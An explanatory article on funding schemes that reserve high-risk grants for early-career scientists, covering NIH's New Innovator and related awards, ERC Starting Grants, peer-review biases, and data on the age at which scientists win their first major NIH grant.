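# Funding schemes that reserve high-risk grants for early-career scientists

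## Why funders set aside risky grants for early-career scientists

Some research funders offer reserved awards, grants for which only researchers at a stated career stage may compete, and ask early-career scientists to propose projects that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. An early-career scientist is roughly a researcher within ten years of finishing a doctorate or clinical training who has not yet won a major independent grant, though the exact definition varies by scheme. Examples include the New Innovator Award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the dominant funder of biomedical research, and the Starting Grants from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of research that scientists propose themselves. Funders of AI alignment research (work on making AI systems safe and faithful to human intent) also pay newcomers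 for speculative work, usually through fellowships and grants to individuals.

The public schemes grew out of a complaint that the usual way of awarding research money favours established scientists and projects that are already half done.

### How a scientist wins a standard grant

The R01 is NIH's standard grant for one investigator's research project. It usually runs for one to five years, and the holder may then compete to renew it. Statistics often cover "R01-equivalent" grants, which include the R01 and a list of comparable awards. The list in NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* includes the New Innovator Award, so NIH counts a scientist who wins one as having won a first major grant.

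*Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) describes how NIH reviews grant applications. Several members of a panel of scientists read each application separately and give it a preliminary score for its likely overall impact on the field. The panel ranks the applications by average score, drops the worst and meets to discuss the rest. Every voting member then gives a final score. NIH funds applications in order of their mean score until the money runs out, and also funds a few below the cut-off, or "pay line". Reviewers also judge five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. Since January 2025 they have grouped these into three factors, according to *Simplified Review Framework for NIH Research Project Grant Applications* (2024), a notice from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. They score two factors and check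 the third only for sufficiency, but all three still count towards the overall score.

Reviewers look for preliminary data, meaning early results that show a proposed project is likely to work. This puts newcomers and bold ideas at a disadvantage, even though the review procedure doesn't exclude them. An established laboratory can produce such results with the staff and equipment from its last grant, while a newcomer may have neither. Until 2006, NIH reviewers explicitly scored the strength of preliminary results, and Stephan and Franzoni report a widespread worry that the overall score still reflects it. "No crystal, no grant" was a saying among scientists who work out the structure of proteins, which usually requires growing a crystal first.

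Judging applicants by track record also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) points out that the average member of an ERC Starting Grant panel looks at more than 100 proposals per call. The quickest way to narrow them down is to glance at each applicant's publications and citations. Unusual papers take longer than ordinary ones to collect citations, so a young scientist with unusual work looks weak on that measure.

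The bias towards safe projects has a separate cause. Franzoni and Veugelers cite an analysis in which reviewers gave a proposal's methods roughly twice the weight of its potential impact. They also describe a flaw in scoring. A reviewer who must rate impact with one number from 1 to 6 will probably give a low number to a project they think has a very small chance of a breakthrough, and may give the same number to one that is nearly certain to produce something minor. The panel then can't tell the two apart by their scores. Discussion may make matters worse. In one experiment that Stephan and Franzoni describe, reviewers tended to lower their scores after learning that a colleague had given a lower one, but did not raise them after learning that a colleague had given a higher one.

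Katalin Karikó, whose research helped make the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 possible, is the usual cautionary example. *Funding risky research* (Franzoni, 2023) reports that she submitted more than 20 proposals while on the faculty of the University of Pennsylvania, received no funding, and lost her faculty position. People remember her case because her research eventually succeeded, but it doesn't show how many rejected proposals deserved rejection. Outsiders can't easily find out, because NIH gives researchers access only to the applications it funded.

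### Risk and novelty

A project's risk is the chance that it yields nothing of value, and its novelty is how much it differs from earlier work. Researchers usually measure novelty by looking for unusual combinations of cited journals. Funders have tended to treat risk and novelty as the same thing. When NIH launched its first high-risk award in 2004, it said in a footnote that it was using "high-risk" and "innovative" interchangeably for simplicity.

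*Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) separates several components of risk. The first two are the chance that the method works and the chance that, if it does, the effect sought appears. Multiplying them gives the chance of the main result, so a method with a 50% chance of working, aimed at an effect with a 10% chance of appearing, succeeds 5% of the time. Another component is what else the project might find. A project that misses its stated aim can still produce something useful, although in some fields, such as protein structure, it produces almost nothing. The team behind the IceCube neutrino detector at the South Pole put early instruments in ice that was too shallow and too full of bubbles, then realised that it had built an extremely sensitive supernova detector. The last component is how much a finding would be worth, which is not necessarily high when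 the risk is high.

Novelty and risk are somewhat related. Franzoni and Stephan cite evidence that the most novel papers collect more citations on average than ordinary ones, but that their citation counts also vary more. Still, either can occur without the other. James Allison spent years studying a single molecule that restrains the immune system, and kept pursuing it as a target for cancer drugs when clinicians were sceptical and pharmaceutical companies uninterested. This was risky, but it continued his earlier work. It led to an approved drug in 2011 and a Nobel Prize in 2018. The Human Genome Project was unprecedented, but the techniques available at the start were enough to guarantee that it would eventually succeed. Nobody knew how long it would take or how much it would cost.

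### The arguments for and against reserving awards

NIH's main argument, given in its *New and Early Stage Investigator Policies*, is that many new investigators have exceptionally innovative ideas but lack the preliminary data they would need to do well in traditional review. NIH created the New Innovator Award for them. In a separate competition, they do not face rivals with a decade of results. This would be a reason to reserve money for newcomers even if their ideas were no bolder than anyone else's.

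Funders who reserve money for early-career scientists need a further reason to make it high-risk. NIH gave one in August 2026, when it described early-career researchers as people "who often have newer and more high-risk ideas", but it said this in passing, in a post about the age of grant winners, and offered no evidence. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) gives a better-supported version of the argument. It cites research suggesting that established scientists seldom change topic for a modest sum, so a funder who wants work in a new area can get it more cheaply from younger people. James Rothman, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in medicine, has spoken as someone who benefited from such risk-taking. He recalled about five years of failure before the first sign of success, and was grateful to have started in the early 1970s, when the US government took bigger risks on young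 scientists.

One argument against reserving high-risk grants for early-career scientists is that it invites the people with the least protection from failure to take the biggest risks. Franzoni and Stephan observe that, unless the research can injure someone, society loses only the money and time spent on a project that finds nothing. The scientist who led it can lose much more, including their reputation, next grant or job. Tenure, the permanent post that a US university grants or refuses after a trial period of several years, protects scientists from most of this, but early-career scientists usually don't have it. Many US biomedical researchers also rely on "soft money", meaning that their grants fund their own salaries. However, a scientist without tenure also gains more from a great success than a tenured one does. Some commentators still conclude that established scientists are better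 candidates for high-risk grants.

Funders can also support risky research without tying it to career stage. In December 2026, the US National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, began offering "2+3" awards for high-risk projects that might fail ordinary review, choosing them from the general pool of R01 applications (*NCI's new "2+3" grants aim to reward high-risk research*, The Cancer Letter, 2026).

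### Who can spread the risk

A funder and a scientist can look at the same project and reasonably want different things. For example, a safe project might have a 90% chance of yielding something worth 1 unit, while a risky one has a 5% chance of yielding something worth 40.

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 5% |
| Value if it succeeds | 1 | 40 |
| Expected value (chance × value) | 0.9 | 2.0 |
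| Expected value of 30 such projects | 27 | 60 |
| Chance of at least one success in 30 | almost 100% | about 79% |

On average, the risky project is worth more than twice as much as the safe one, and a funder can come close to that average by backing many risky projects. If it funds 30 of them that succeed or fail independently, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). A single success would return 40 units, while 30 safe projects could return at most 30 in total.

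Azoulay and Li make the same point with a larger example, in which 200,000 projects cost $1 million each and almost all fail, but together they have an 87% chance of producing a cure for cancer. (This figure requires each project to have about one chance in 100,000 of success; the percentage they print is a hundred times smaller.) Both calculations depend heavily on the projects succeeding or failing independently. Thirty projects that all rest on one hypothesis are closer to one bet than to thirty, because they are all likely to fail if the hypothesis is wrong. For many years, NIH's spending on Alzheimer's disease went mainly to one hypothesis, that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid cause the disorder.

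A scientist may have time for only one project before a tenure decision and need it to succeed to keep the job. The safe project gives a 90% chance of keeping the job, and the risky one gives 5%. The 40 units do little to offset this risk for the scientist, since most of them go to other people and they arrive only if the project succeeds. A funder can spread the risk over many scientists, but one scientist can't run enough projects to do the same. Running three risky projects at once would raise the chance only to 14%, and matching the safe project would take 45.

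A grant that pays for a risky project closes this gap only if it also changes what happens to the scientist after the project fails, as it still does 95% of the time. For the risky choice to offer as much job security as the safe one, the university would have to keep about 89% of the scientists whose risky projects failed. A scientist who also cares about the discovery, or the fame it would bring, might accept a lower chance of being kept, but a funder cannot grant that leniency itself because it does not decide who gets tenure.

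A funder does control its own next funding decision. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder, supports its investigators for five years. According to Azoulay and Li, it mostly asks at the first renewal whether they have used their freedom to try new directions. NIH's first high-risk award, by contrast, was not renewable. NIH expected winners to seek later support through traditional routes, which meant going back to the reviewers who wanted preliminary data.

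### How the schemes began

That first award was the Pioneer Award, which NIH established in January 2004 in response to what it called "the perception, if not the reality" that its peer review was too conservative. NIH received about 1,000 nominations in the first year and chose nine winners. The Pioneer Award has always been open to scientists at any career stage.

A version reserved for early-career scientists followed in 2007, when NIH (2007) announced the first 29 New Innovator Awards, for investigators who had not yet held an R01 or a similar grant. The European Union founded the ERC the same year with the explicit aim of funding high-risk, high-gain research. Franzoni and Veugelers note that the ERC has since changed its mission statement to supporting excellent research in general.

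In September 2008, NIH (2008) applied the New Innovator Award's ten-year limit to the R01, creating a formal category called the early-stage investigator. NIH's *Early Stage Investigator (ESI) Policies* now define this as someone within ten years of the final research degree or the end of clinical training, whichever is later, who has not yet won a substantial independent NIH grant. NIH created the category because the average age at first R01 had risen by more than five years. From February 2009, early-stage investigators still competed with everyone else, but NIH told reviewers to expect less preliminary data from them and to focus more on the proposed approach than on the track record. This helps newcomers with sound plans much more than those with risky ones, because reviewers look at the approach for signs that a project might not work.

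The preference reaches far more people than the reserved award does. In fiscal 2026, a record 1,648 early-stage investigators received R01-equivalent grants, a quarter more than the ten-year average, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026), a Newsroom America report. Of the 1,735 scientists who won their first R01-equivalent grant in fiscal 2025, 41 did so with a New Innovator Award, by NIH's count.

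## What the public schemes require, pay and select for

The New Innovator Award is one of four grants in NIH's High-Risk, High-Reward Research programme. The money comes mainly from the Common Fund, which the NIH director's office runs for work that spans NIH's institutes. According to NIH's April 2025 planning document, *Concept Clearance of Common Fund High-Risk, High-Reward Research Program NOFOs*, NIH reserves the New Innovator Award and the Early Independence Award for people early in their careers. The Early Independence Award goes to people who have just finished their training. Scientists at any career stage can compete for the other two, the Pioneer Award and the Transformative Research Award.

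The table gives the terms that NIH set in June 2026 for awards starting in 2027. Direct costs are the costs of the research itself, such as staff, supplies and equipment. NIH pays the institution's overheads on top.

| | New Innovator | Early Independence | Pioneer | Transformative Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Early-stage investigators with an independent post by September 2027 | People finishing a doctorate or clinical training between May 2025 and September 2027 | One scientist at any career stage | One scientist or a team, at any career stage |
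| Direct costs per year | Up to $475,000 | Up to $350,000 | $700,000 | No fixed limit |
| Maximum length | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Awards expected | About 30 | About 10 | About 7 | About 7 |
| Budget for fiscal 2027 | $23 million | $5.7 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Minimum share of research time | 25% | 80% | 51% for three years, then 33% and 25% | None set |
| Preliminary data | Optional | Optional | Not required | Not required |
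| Must be a new direction for the applicant | No | No | Yes | No |

About 40 of the 54 awards are reserved for early-career scientists, but they account for a smaller share of the money, about 64%, because the open awards are larger. The budgets appear to cover a single year. Thirty New Innovator Awards at $475,000 a year come to $14.25 million in direct costs, and overheads of about 61% would bring that to $23 million. At that rate, five years of funding would cost roughly $115 million.

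### Who can win a New Innovator Award

NIH (2026) limits the New Innovator Award to early-stage investigators, so the ten-year limit and the bar on earlier substantial NIH grants both apply. NIH can extend the ten years for reasons such as childbirth, illness or caring for family. Scientists apply alone, through a US institution, and can submit only one application per round.

Applicants must also hold an independent research post by 1 September 2027. NIH defines this as a post that automatically makes its holder eligible to apply for an R01 and comes with facilities from the institution. The rule excludes most postdocs, who work under a senior scientist for some years after the doctorate. A postdoc can apply only if an institution promises in writing that they will hold an independent faculty post by that date. Applications closed on 17 August 2026, so a postdoc needed that promise up to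 about a year before starting the job.

Nearly all applicants have therefore already satisfied a faculty hiring committee, which usually looks hard at publications. Newcomers don't have to compete with established scientists for the grant, but the award can't help someone whose unusual work kept them from getting a faculty job.

Applicants for the New Innovator Award can have an R01 application under review at the same time, as long as the two projects don't overlap. They lose their eligibility for the award if the R01 starts first.

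### What the New Innovator Award pays for

A winner can receive up to $2.375 million in direct costs over five years, an average of $475,000 a year. In April 2025, the limit was still $300,000 a year. NIH does not accept detailed budgets.

Winners must give the project at least a quarter of their research time, or three months a year, and can change direction as they see fit. The low minimum leaves a scientist facing a tenure decision time for a safer project alongside the risky one. Continued funding through the five years depends on Congress providing the money and on satisfactory performance, and NIH can end a grant that it decides no longer serves its goals or priorities.

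In place of the specific aims that an R01 applicant lists, the applicant writes an essay of up to ten pages. It covers:

- the problem, and why solving it would matter to a broad area of research
- what makes the approach unusually innovative, and what the applicant will do if it fails
- evidence of the applicant's own creativity, such as a habit of questioning accepted ideas
- why the project suits this award better than a traditional grant.

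NIH tells applicants to leave out a detailed experimental plan and to state prominently that they have done so to comply with the rules, presumably so that reviewers used to ordinary applications don't mark them down. Preliminary data are optional, but this only partly protects applicants who have none, because others can include promising early results, which may well impress reviewers.

### How NIH reviews New Innovator applications

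The review takes most of a year:

1. The applicant picks two of eight broad fields, such as neuroscience or chemical biology. NIH uses the choice only to assign reviewers, and applicants in all fields compete for the same money.
2. Reviewers in those fields read every application and assess it remotely.
3. A second group of reviewers, chosen for their broad scientific perspective, looks at the results. They decide which applications to discuss, then meet to discuss and score them. The meetings for the 2026 applications are due in March 2027.
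4. The Council of Councils, an advisory body to NIH, reviews the recommended applications in May.
5. NIH makes the final choice. Besides scientific merit and available funds, it considers whether the applicant could lead groundbreaking work "despite inherent risks", and whether the winning projects are well balanced across science. Grants can start from July.

Bringing in generalists at the third step could help unusual projects. Specialists are best placed to see why a method might fail, but they may be attached to the approach the applicant wants to replace. NIH gives the generalists the specialists' assessments, so a hostile review can still hurt an application's chances.

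Both groups still score NIH's five traditional criteria separately. Of the four awards, only the Transformative Research Award uses the newer three-factor system. NIH tells New Innovator reviewers to emphasise the importance of the problem, the novelty of the approach, and evidence that the applicant can do creative research. Reviewers also consider whether the applicant has a record of unusual innovation and of overcoming substantial technical or conceptual hurdles. They look for originality in that record as well as productivity.

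The final score has the same weakness as an ordinary grant score, because it combines the chance of success and the value of success in one number. Reviewers rate "the likelihood for the project to exert a sustained, powerful influence" on its field. They must also consider whether the applicant will manage "particularly risky aspects" of the project. NIH tries to make reviewers more tolerant of risk through its instructions, but it hasn't given them a separate way to record that a project is both unlikely to work and worth trying.

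### Skipping the postdoc

The Early Independence Award lets new scientists start an independent research programme straight after a doctorate or clinical training. NIH (2026) requires that applicants still depend on others when they apply. They must need a mentor's approval for the direction of their research, rely mainly on another scientist's funding, have no research space of their own, and need a special exception to apply for an R01.

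An institution must nevertheless guarantee them an independent post by the time the project starts. The post can be temporary. The institution can also make the offer conditional on winning the award, which removes some of the difficulty that postdocs face with the New Innovator Award. But each institution can submit only two applications, so many candidates must first win a contest inside their own university. NIH asks the institution to explain how and why it chose its candidate.

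The award pays up to $350,000 a year in direct costs, up from $250,000 in April 2025. Winners must spend 80% of their time on the project for the first two years. After that, the 80% can include other research they lead.

Three experts in the subject score each application. A panel from many fields then considers their comments and picks the strongest applications to discuss. NIH tells reviewers to emphasise the qualities of the investigator and the support from the institution. Reviewers also read three to five letters of reference about the applicant's skills in science, leadership, mentoring and management. Applicants must explain what is innovative about the project, but also their own strengths and weaknesses, their career plan, and what they will do if they don't win. NIH is therefore taking a risk mainly on a person who has never run a laboratory, and the project itself need not be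 especially likely to fail.

NIH is also more involved in how the university treats the winner. The university must describe the laboratory space, staff, mentoring and protected research time that it will provide. NIH visits near the end of the first year and can reduce or end the funding if the support is inadequate. The university must also state in advance whether it expects to keep the scientist after the award or help them move elsewhere, though it is not obliged to keep a scientist whose project fails. NIH asks for no such statement from universities that host New Innovator winners.

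### The Pioneer Award and its demand for a new direction

The Pioneer Award's defining condition is that applicants change direction. NIH (2026) requires ideas that differ substantially from the applicant's current research and from work under way elsewhere. The project can build on the applicant's expertise, but it can't be an obvious extension or a larger version of what they already do.

This rule selects for one kind of novelty and would exclude some very risky research. James Allison, for example, might have struggled to qualify with his long pursuit of a single immune molecule, because it continued his earlier work. The New Innovator Award has no such condition, so a new investigator can propose to continue research begun as a postdoc if it is bold enough.

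For the first three years, winners must spend at least 51% of their research time, which excludes teaching, administration and clinical work, on the project. Scientists who already have large commitments must cut back on their other grants. The minimum falls to 33% in the fourth year and 25% in the fifth to help winners move to other sources of support, because they can't renew the award. These terms are much riskier for a scientist without tenure than those of the New Innovator Award, because more than half of their research time goes into one project that could fail.

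A single panel reviews the applications and generally discusses the top half. Outside experts then interview the most outstanding candidates. Each applicant also needs three letters of reference about their innovativeness and creativity. Reviewers look for evidence of past innovation, which established scientists have had more time to accumulate, but newcomers have fewer existing grants to cut back. The rules alone don't make clear which advantage matters more.

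### The Transformative Research Award and the end of anonymous review

NIH intends the Transformative Research Award for projects that could overturn a basic idea in a field, change how scientists do research, or greatly improve health. It accepts applications from individuals and teams and sets no upper limit on the budget, but the budget must fit the scope of the work (NIH, 2026). Applicants argue from the logic of the idea, without a detailed experimental plan or extensive preliminary data.

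The review has three phases. A panel of scientists with broad expertise first reads a short statement of each project and picks out the applications with the most transformative potential. Specialists then write critiques of those applications. Finally, the panel considers the critiques, decides which applications to discuss, and scores them. Applicants rejected in the first phase receive no critique.

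NIH's instructions for this award address failure more directly than those for the New Innovator Award. When a project's feasibility is unclear, reviewers consider whether the possible advance is large enough to compensate. They also consider whether the timeline gives confidence that the team will either finish the project or "demonstrate conclusively that it cannot be completed". A clear negative result is therefore an acceptable outcome, at least at the review stage.

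NIH expects results sooner. By the end of the grant, it wants results with the potential for transformative impact, and it doesn't want projects whose impact would come only after further grants. James Rothman failed for five years before his first sign of success, which would have used up the whole grant period.

Reviewers of this award used to assess anonymised applications. In April 2025, NIH announced that it would end this practice because the three-factor system puts less emphasis on the investigator and the institution. Reviewers do not score either one under that system, but they do score the importance of the research and its rigour and feasibility.

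The new system is a weak substitute for anonymity. Reviewers who know that a project comes from a famous laboratory may more readily believe it is feasible, and their judgement of the investigators still counts towards the overall score. The change matters especially for early-career scientists, because here they compete directly with established ones. NIH's planning document offered no evidence that the new system reduces the advantage of a well-known name as much as hiding the name did.

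### The October 2026 round

In October 2026, NIH made 58 new awards across the four schemes, worth $237.5 million, as The Cancer Letter's *NIH awards $237.5M to advance biomedical and behavioral research* (2026) reported. NIH had planned a slightly smaller round. NIH's *Concept Clearance* (2025) gave the expected split for fiscal 2026:

| Award | Planned number |
|---|---|
| New Innovator | 26 |
| Early Independence | 13 |
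| Pioneer | 8 |
| Transformative Research | 7 |
| Total | 54 |

Under that plan, 39 of the 54 awards (72%) would go to early-career scientists. NIH had said its institutes might fund additional awards, which could explain the four extra.

Xin Gu and Nicholas Polizzi won New Innovator Awards, according to Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Two Dana-Farber Researchers Receive Prestigious New Innovator Award* (2026). Caltech (2026) reported two grants from the wider programme, one to Mitchell Guttman to build a better platform for developing antibodies and one to Markus Meister to study how the brain organises human behaviour.

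The programme has recently made fewer but larger awards. In October 2024 it announced 67 awards worth over $207 million, or about $3.1 million each (NIH, 2024). The 2026 awards average about $4.1 million. Larger grants give each scientist more time and equipment, but making fewer of them reduces the number of independent attempts at a breakthrough.

### ERC Starting Grants

Under the ERC's annual work programme for 2025, researchers of any nationality could apply for a Starting Grant if they had received their doctorate between two and seven years earlier, with extra time for reasons such as parental leave or illness. The ERC offered up to €1.5 million over five years, and up to €1 million more for costs such as moving to Europe or buying major equipment. Winners had to spend at least half their working time on the project.

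The Starting Grant is closed to scientists who have just finished a doctorate, who can apply for NIH's Early Independence Award, and to those nine years past it, who may still qualify for NIH's New Innovator Award. Unlike NIH, the ERC doesn't exclude people because they have already won a large national grant.

The ERC is also more open to postdocs, because applicants don't need a faculty post. An institution in the European Union or an associated country must agree to host the project and employ the winner for the length of the grant. A Starting Grant can therefore give a scientist independence for the first time, whereas a New Innovator Award usually goes to someone who is already independent.

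Panels judge both the project and the researcher on scientific excellence alone, in two steps. Panel members first read a short version of the proposal along with the applicant's CV and track record, then choose who goes forward. In the second step, outside specialists also assess the full proposal, and the panel interviews the applicants before ranking them.

When excellence is the only criterion, panels don't consider factors such as nationality or the immediate usefulness of the research. But the criterion doesn't tell them how to treat a brilliant idea that will probably fail. One member may see the likely failure as a flaw in the proposal and another as an unavoidable part of ambitious research, and both can defend their view as a judgement of excellence. Risky proposals also have to pass the first step, when panel members have many proposals to assess and little time for each.

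Under the ERC's 2025 rules, a low score at the first step of evaluation could bar a researcher from applying again for one or two years, a large part of the five-year eligibility window. This discourages weak applications, but may also deter researchers from proposing unconventional ideas. NIH lets unsuccessful New Innovator applicants reapply the next year if they are still eligible, but forbids them to mention the earlier attempt.

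In the 2025 competition, the ERC funded 478 of 3,928 proposals (about 12%), for a total of €761 million. It awarded around 16 times as many grants as the number of New Innovator Awards NIH expects to make in fiscal 2027. The ERC covers every academic field, including the humanities, whereas NIH covers only biomedical and behavioural research.

### Which schemes combine career stage and risk

Several other NIH schemes separate the two aims that the New Innovator Award combines, funding early-career scientists and funding high-risk research. For example, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which funds basic biology, offers a version of its R35 grant, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, for early-stage investigators. The grant supports a scientist's whole research programme instead of one project with fixed aims, usually with up to $250,000 a year in direct costs for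 five years. The scientist can therefore follow unexpected results, but applicants don't have to propose anything unlikely to work.

The Stephen Katz award, an R01 for early-stage investigators that NIH launched in 2020, required applicants to propose a change in research direction. NIH would withdraw any application that contained preliminary data for the project. This ban protects newcomers better than the New Innovator Award's rule, which makes preliminary data optional, because nobody can gain an advantage by submitting early results. However, a project in a new direction with no data behind it may still be fairly safe if its methods are well established.

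By contrast, the National Cancer Institute's "2+3" awards, reported by The Cancer Letter, are for high-risk research but are not reserved for a particular career stage. NIH has also begun to reserve opportunities for newcomers outside project grants. Its Generation Discovery initiative, described in *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery*, aims to recruit 100 early-career scientists into NIH's own laboratories over three years.

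| Scheme | Reserved by career stage | Asks for risky or unconventional research |
|---|---|---|
| New Innovator Award | Yes | Yes |
| Early Independence Award | Yes | Partly, with more emphasis on the person and institution |
| Katz R01 | Yes | Partly, through a new direction without preliminary data |
| R35 for early-stage investigators | Yes | No |
| ERC Starting Grant | Yes | Not as a separate criterion |
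| Pioneer Award | No | Yes, in a new direction |
| Transformative Research Award | No | Yes |
| National Cancer Institute "2+3" award | No | Yes |

Even the schemes marked "yes" in the last column don't select directly for a high chance of failure. NIH asks New Innovator applicants for bold, highly innovative research, which it expects will probably be risky, and asks how they will deal with the risk, but it doesn't ask them to estimate the chance that the project will work. An applicant with an unusual idea that is almost certain to succeed can therefore meet the requirements, and will probably convince a panel more easily than someone with an equally unusual idea that is likely to fail.

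## What grant records show about age at the first major grant

The rising age at first R01 led NIH to favour early-stage investigators, and NIH still tracks that age as a sign of how soon scientists become independent. Its figures cover all first-time winners of R01-equivalent grants, including people too far past their training to count as early-stage investigators.

### A long rise, then a plateau

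In August 2026, NIH described the age at first R01-equivalent grant as stable. The median was 42 in every fiscal year from 2021 to 2025 except 2024, when it was 43. The mean is about a year higher because a few people win their first grant very late. It was 43.4 in 2021, 43.9 in 2024 and 43.1 in 2025.

Two months later, NIH (2026) announced that the age had climbed from 38 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 2025. (The announcement calls 42 the average, but it is the median.) Both statements are true, because almost all of the rise came before 2010. This is clearest among scientists with PhDs, who make up most first-time awardees:

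| Year | Average age of PhDs at first major NIH grant |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 34.3 |
| 2004 | 41.7 |
| 2011 | 42.4 |
| 2020 | 42.5 |
| 2025 | 42.1 |

The first two figures come from *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*, the next two from *Physician-scientists in the United States at 2020*, and the last from NIH. NIH has changed its definition of a first-time investigator, so differences of a few tenths of a year mean little. But the average rose by more than seven years between 1970 and 2004, and by less than half a year over the next two decades. The figure for all degrees fits the same pattern, since it was already 42.6 in fiscal 2007, according to NIH's *Average Age of Principal Investigators* (2008).

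The plateau surprised people who had expected the earlier trend to continue. New investigators with PhDs averaged 42.6 years old in 2016, whereas *The Effects of Aging* cites projections for new investigators of 48, or even 54, by that year.

### Differences by degree and by grant

In fiscal 2025, the median age at first R01-equivalent grant was 41 for PhDs, 43 for MDs, 45 for people with both degrees, and 46 for people with other degrees, such as dentists and vets. NIH suggests that physicians may start later because of their extra years of clinical training.

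The differences between types of grant are larger:

| First R01-equivalent grant, fiscal 2025 | People | Mean age | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Independence Award | 12 | 34.0 | 34 |
| New Innovator Award | 41 | 37.4 | 37 |
| Pioneer Award | 8 | 38.1 | 37 |
| R35 | 299 | 40.1 | 39 |
| R01 | 1,230 | 44.1 | 43 |
| All types, including others | 1,735 | 43.1 | 42 |

New Innovators are typically six years younger than people whose first major grant is an R01, partly because the award's ten-year limit keeps older newcomers out. The gap therefore doesn't show that the award brings independence six years sooner. Early-stage investigators generally are a fairer comparison because they face the same limit. Their median age was 40 in fiscal 2025, according to NIH, about three years older than New Innovators. Some of that three-year gap probably reflects who applies and whom the reviewers pick.

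### Why first-time awardees became older

There are four main explanations for the rise: longer training, an ageing workforce, later retirement and tougher competition for grants.

Daniels (2015), in *A generation at risk*, describes longer training and the later faculty jobs that result as a leading explanation for the rising age at first major grant. The best evidence for it comes from *Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce* (Antman, Gorelik and colleagues, 2021). The team worked at the institute and could examine its applications as well as its awards, from fiscal 1990 to 2016. The median gap between PhD and first R01 rose from 6 to 12 years, while the age at which people finished their PhDs rose only slightly.

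About two-thirds of the extra time passed before scientists first applied for an R01. The remaining third, roughly two years, passed between the first application and the first award. NIH reviewers might still have indirectly caused some of the delay before the first application, if scientists put off applying until they had enough preliminary data to satisfy the reviewers.

A shortage of faculty jobs probably explains much of the wait for a first major grant. Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues (2011), in *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States*, report that 55% of new US bioscience PhDs in 1973 had a tenure-track post within six years. By 2006 the share was 15%. Between 1981 and 2006, the number of life sciences postdocs nearly tripled, from 5,200 to 14,450, while full-time faculty posts in biology grew by 58%, from 40,900 to 64,500.

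The second and third explanations concern older scientists. Blau and Weinberg (2017), in *Why the US science and engineering workforce is aging rapidly*, modelled how scientists enter and leave the workforce, using survey data on about 73,000 people with doctorates. The average age of US scientists rose from 45.1 in 1993 to 48.6 in 2010, mostly because the large baby-boom generation grew older. With entry and exit rates held at 1993 levels, the model still reproduced about 80% of the change in the age distribution. Later retirement accounted for 8% of the rise in the average age. After 1994, US universities could no longer force professors to retire at 70, and by 2008 the spike in retirements at that age had vanished.

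However, this evidence is about the age of all scientists, and a workforce can grow older without its newcomers being any older. Older scientists delay newcomers only if they occupy jobs or win money that newcomers would otherwise have had. Antman and colleagues suggest this may have happened, but they did not measure it. The timing also only partly fits this explanation. The age at first grant was rising well before 1994, and it levelled off in the mid-2000s, when the workforce was still ageing, according to Blau and Weinberg's model.

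The evidence on competition is mixed. Antman and colleagues compared funding rates across nine age groups in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2016. Rates fell for every group, with no significant difference between groups in any year. The institute's grant holders grew older because many more older people applied. The number of applicants aged 50 to 54 quadrupled and the number aged 65 to 69 rose eightfold, while the number aged 35 to 39 stayed flat. This counts against the idea that reviewers increasingly disfavored young applicants.

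But first-time investigators aren't necessarily young, and they had a lower success rate than those NIH had funded before. In 2006, NIH funded 14.8% of proposals from first-time investigators and 17.5% of those from previously funded ones, according to Matthews and colleagues. Extra money didn't necessarily help newcomers either. When Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, the National Cancer Institute's awards to people aged 45 to 64 rose sharply, and the share going to younger people shrank. Scientists who already had laboratories were in the best position to apply for the new money.

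The best-supported explanation for the late age at first major grant is the long wait before scientists first apply. This limits how much a reserved award can lower that age. The New Innovator Award requires a faculty post or a firm promise of one, so it reaches scientists after most of the delay. The Early Independence Award comes much sooner, but it goes to only about a dozen people a year.

Antman and colleagues credit NIH's wider preference for early-stage investigators with stopping a further rise in the time to a first R01, but in their data that time began to level off in 2005, four years before the policy took effect. The policy's ten-year limit also covers a shrinking share of newcomers. Among PhDs winning their first R01 from the institute, 65% did so within ten years of the doctorate in 1996–2002, but only 46% in 2010–2016. Antman and colleagues suggest that a limit of 12 or 13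 years would bring the share back to its original level, though it might also raise the average age at first grant.

The general medical sciences institute's R35 may have done more. *From improvised to intentional*, an article on the careers of physician-scientists, credits it with lowering the age at first independent award by one to two years. The article also reports that funding a larger share of early-stage applications doesn't lead more early-stage investigators to apply. This is what one would expect if the main obstacle is getting the job.

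### How much the New Innovator Award moves the average

The 41 New Innovators among the first-time awardees of fiscal 2025 had a mean age of 37.4, and all 1,735 had a mean of 43.1. Removing the New Innovators gives the mean for everyone else:

(1,735 × 43.1 − 41 × 37.4) ÷ 1,694 ≈ 43.2

The difference is about 0.14 years, or seven weeks. Even in fiscal 2022, when 90 people won their first major grant this way, the difference was only about 0.2 years by the same calculation. To lower the 2025 mean by a full year with New Innovator Awards alone, NIH would have needed to make about 410 of them to first-time awardees, ten times as many as it did.

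This calculation assumes that the 41 would never otherwise have won a major grant, which is unlikely for such strong candidates. The award's effect depends on when they would have won one. If all of them would have won an R01 in the same year, the award did not change the average. If each would have waited two more years, and the same was true of earlier winners, the award lowered the average by 41 × 2 ÷ 1,735 years, or about 17 days. With a five-year wait, it would be about six weeks. The effect also depends on how NIH would otherwise have spent the money, since it might have funded other newcomers who were younger or older than average.

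The award could still make a large difference to the people who win it, but there are too few of them to noticeably change a national average.

### The fall in fiscal 2025

The age figures looked slightly better in fiscal 2025, but it was a bad year for newcomers. NIH counts how many early-stage investigators applied for new R01-equivalent grants and how many won at least one:

| Fiscal year | Applicants | Awardees | Funding rate |
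|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,410 | 1,513 | 28.0% |
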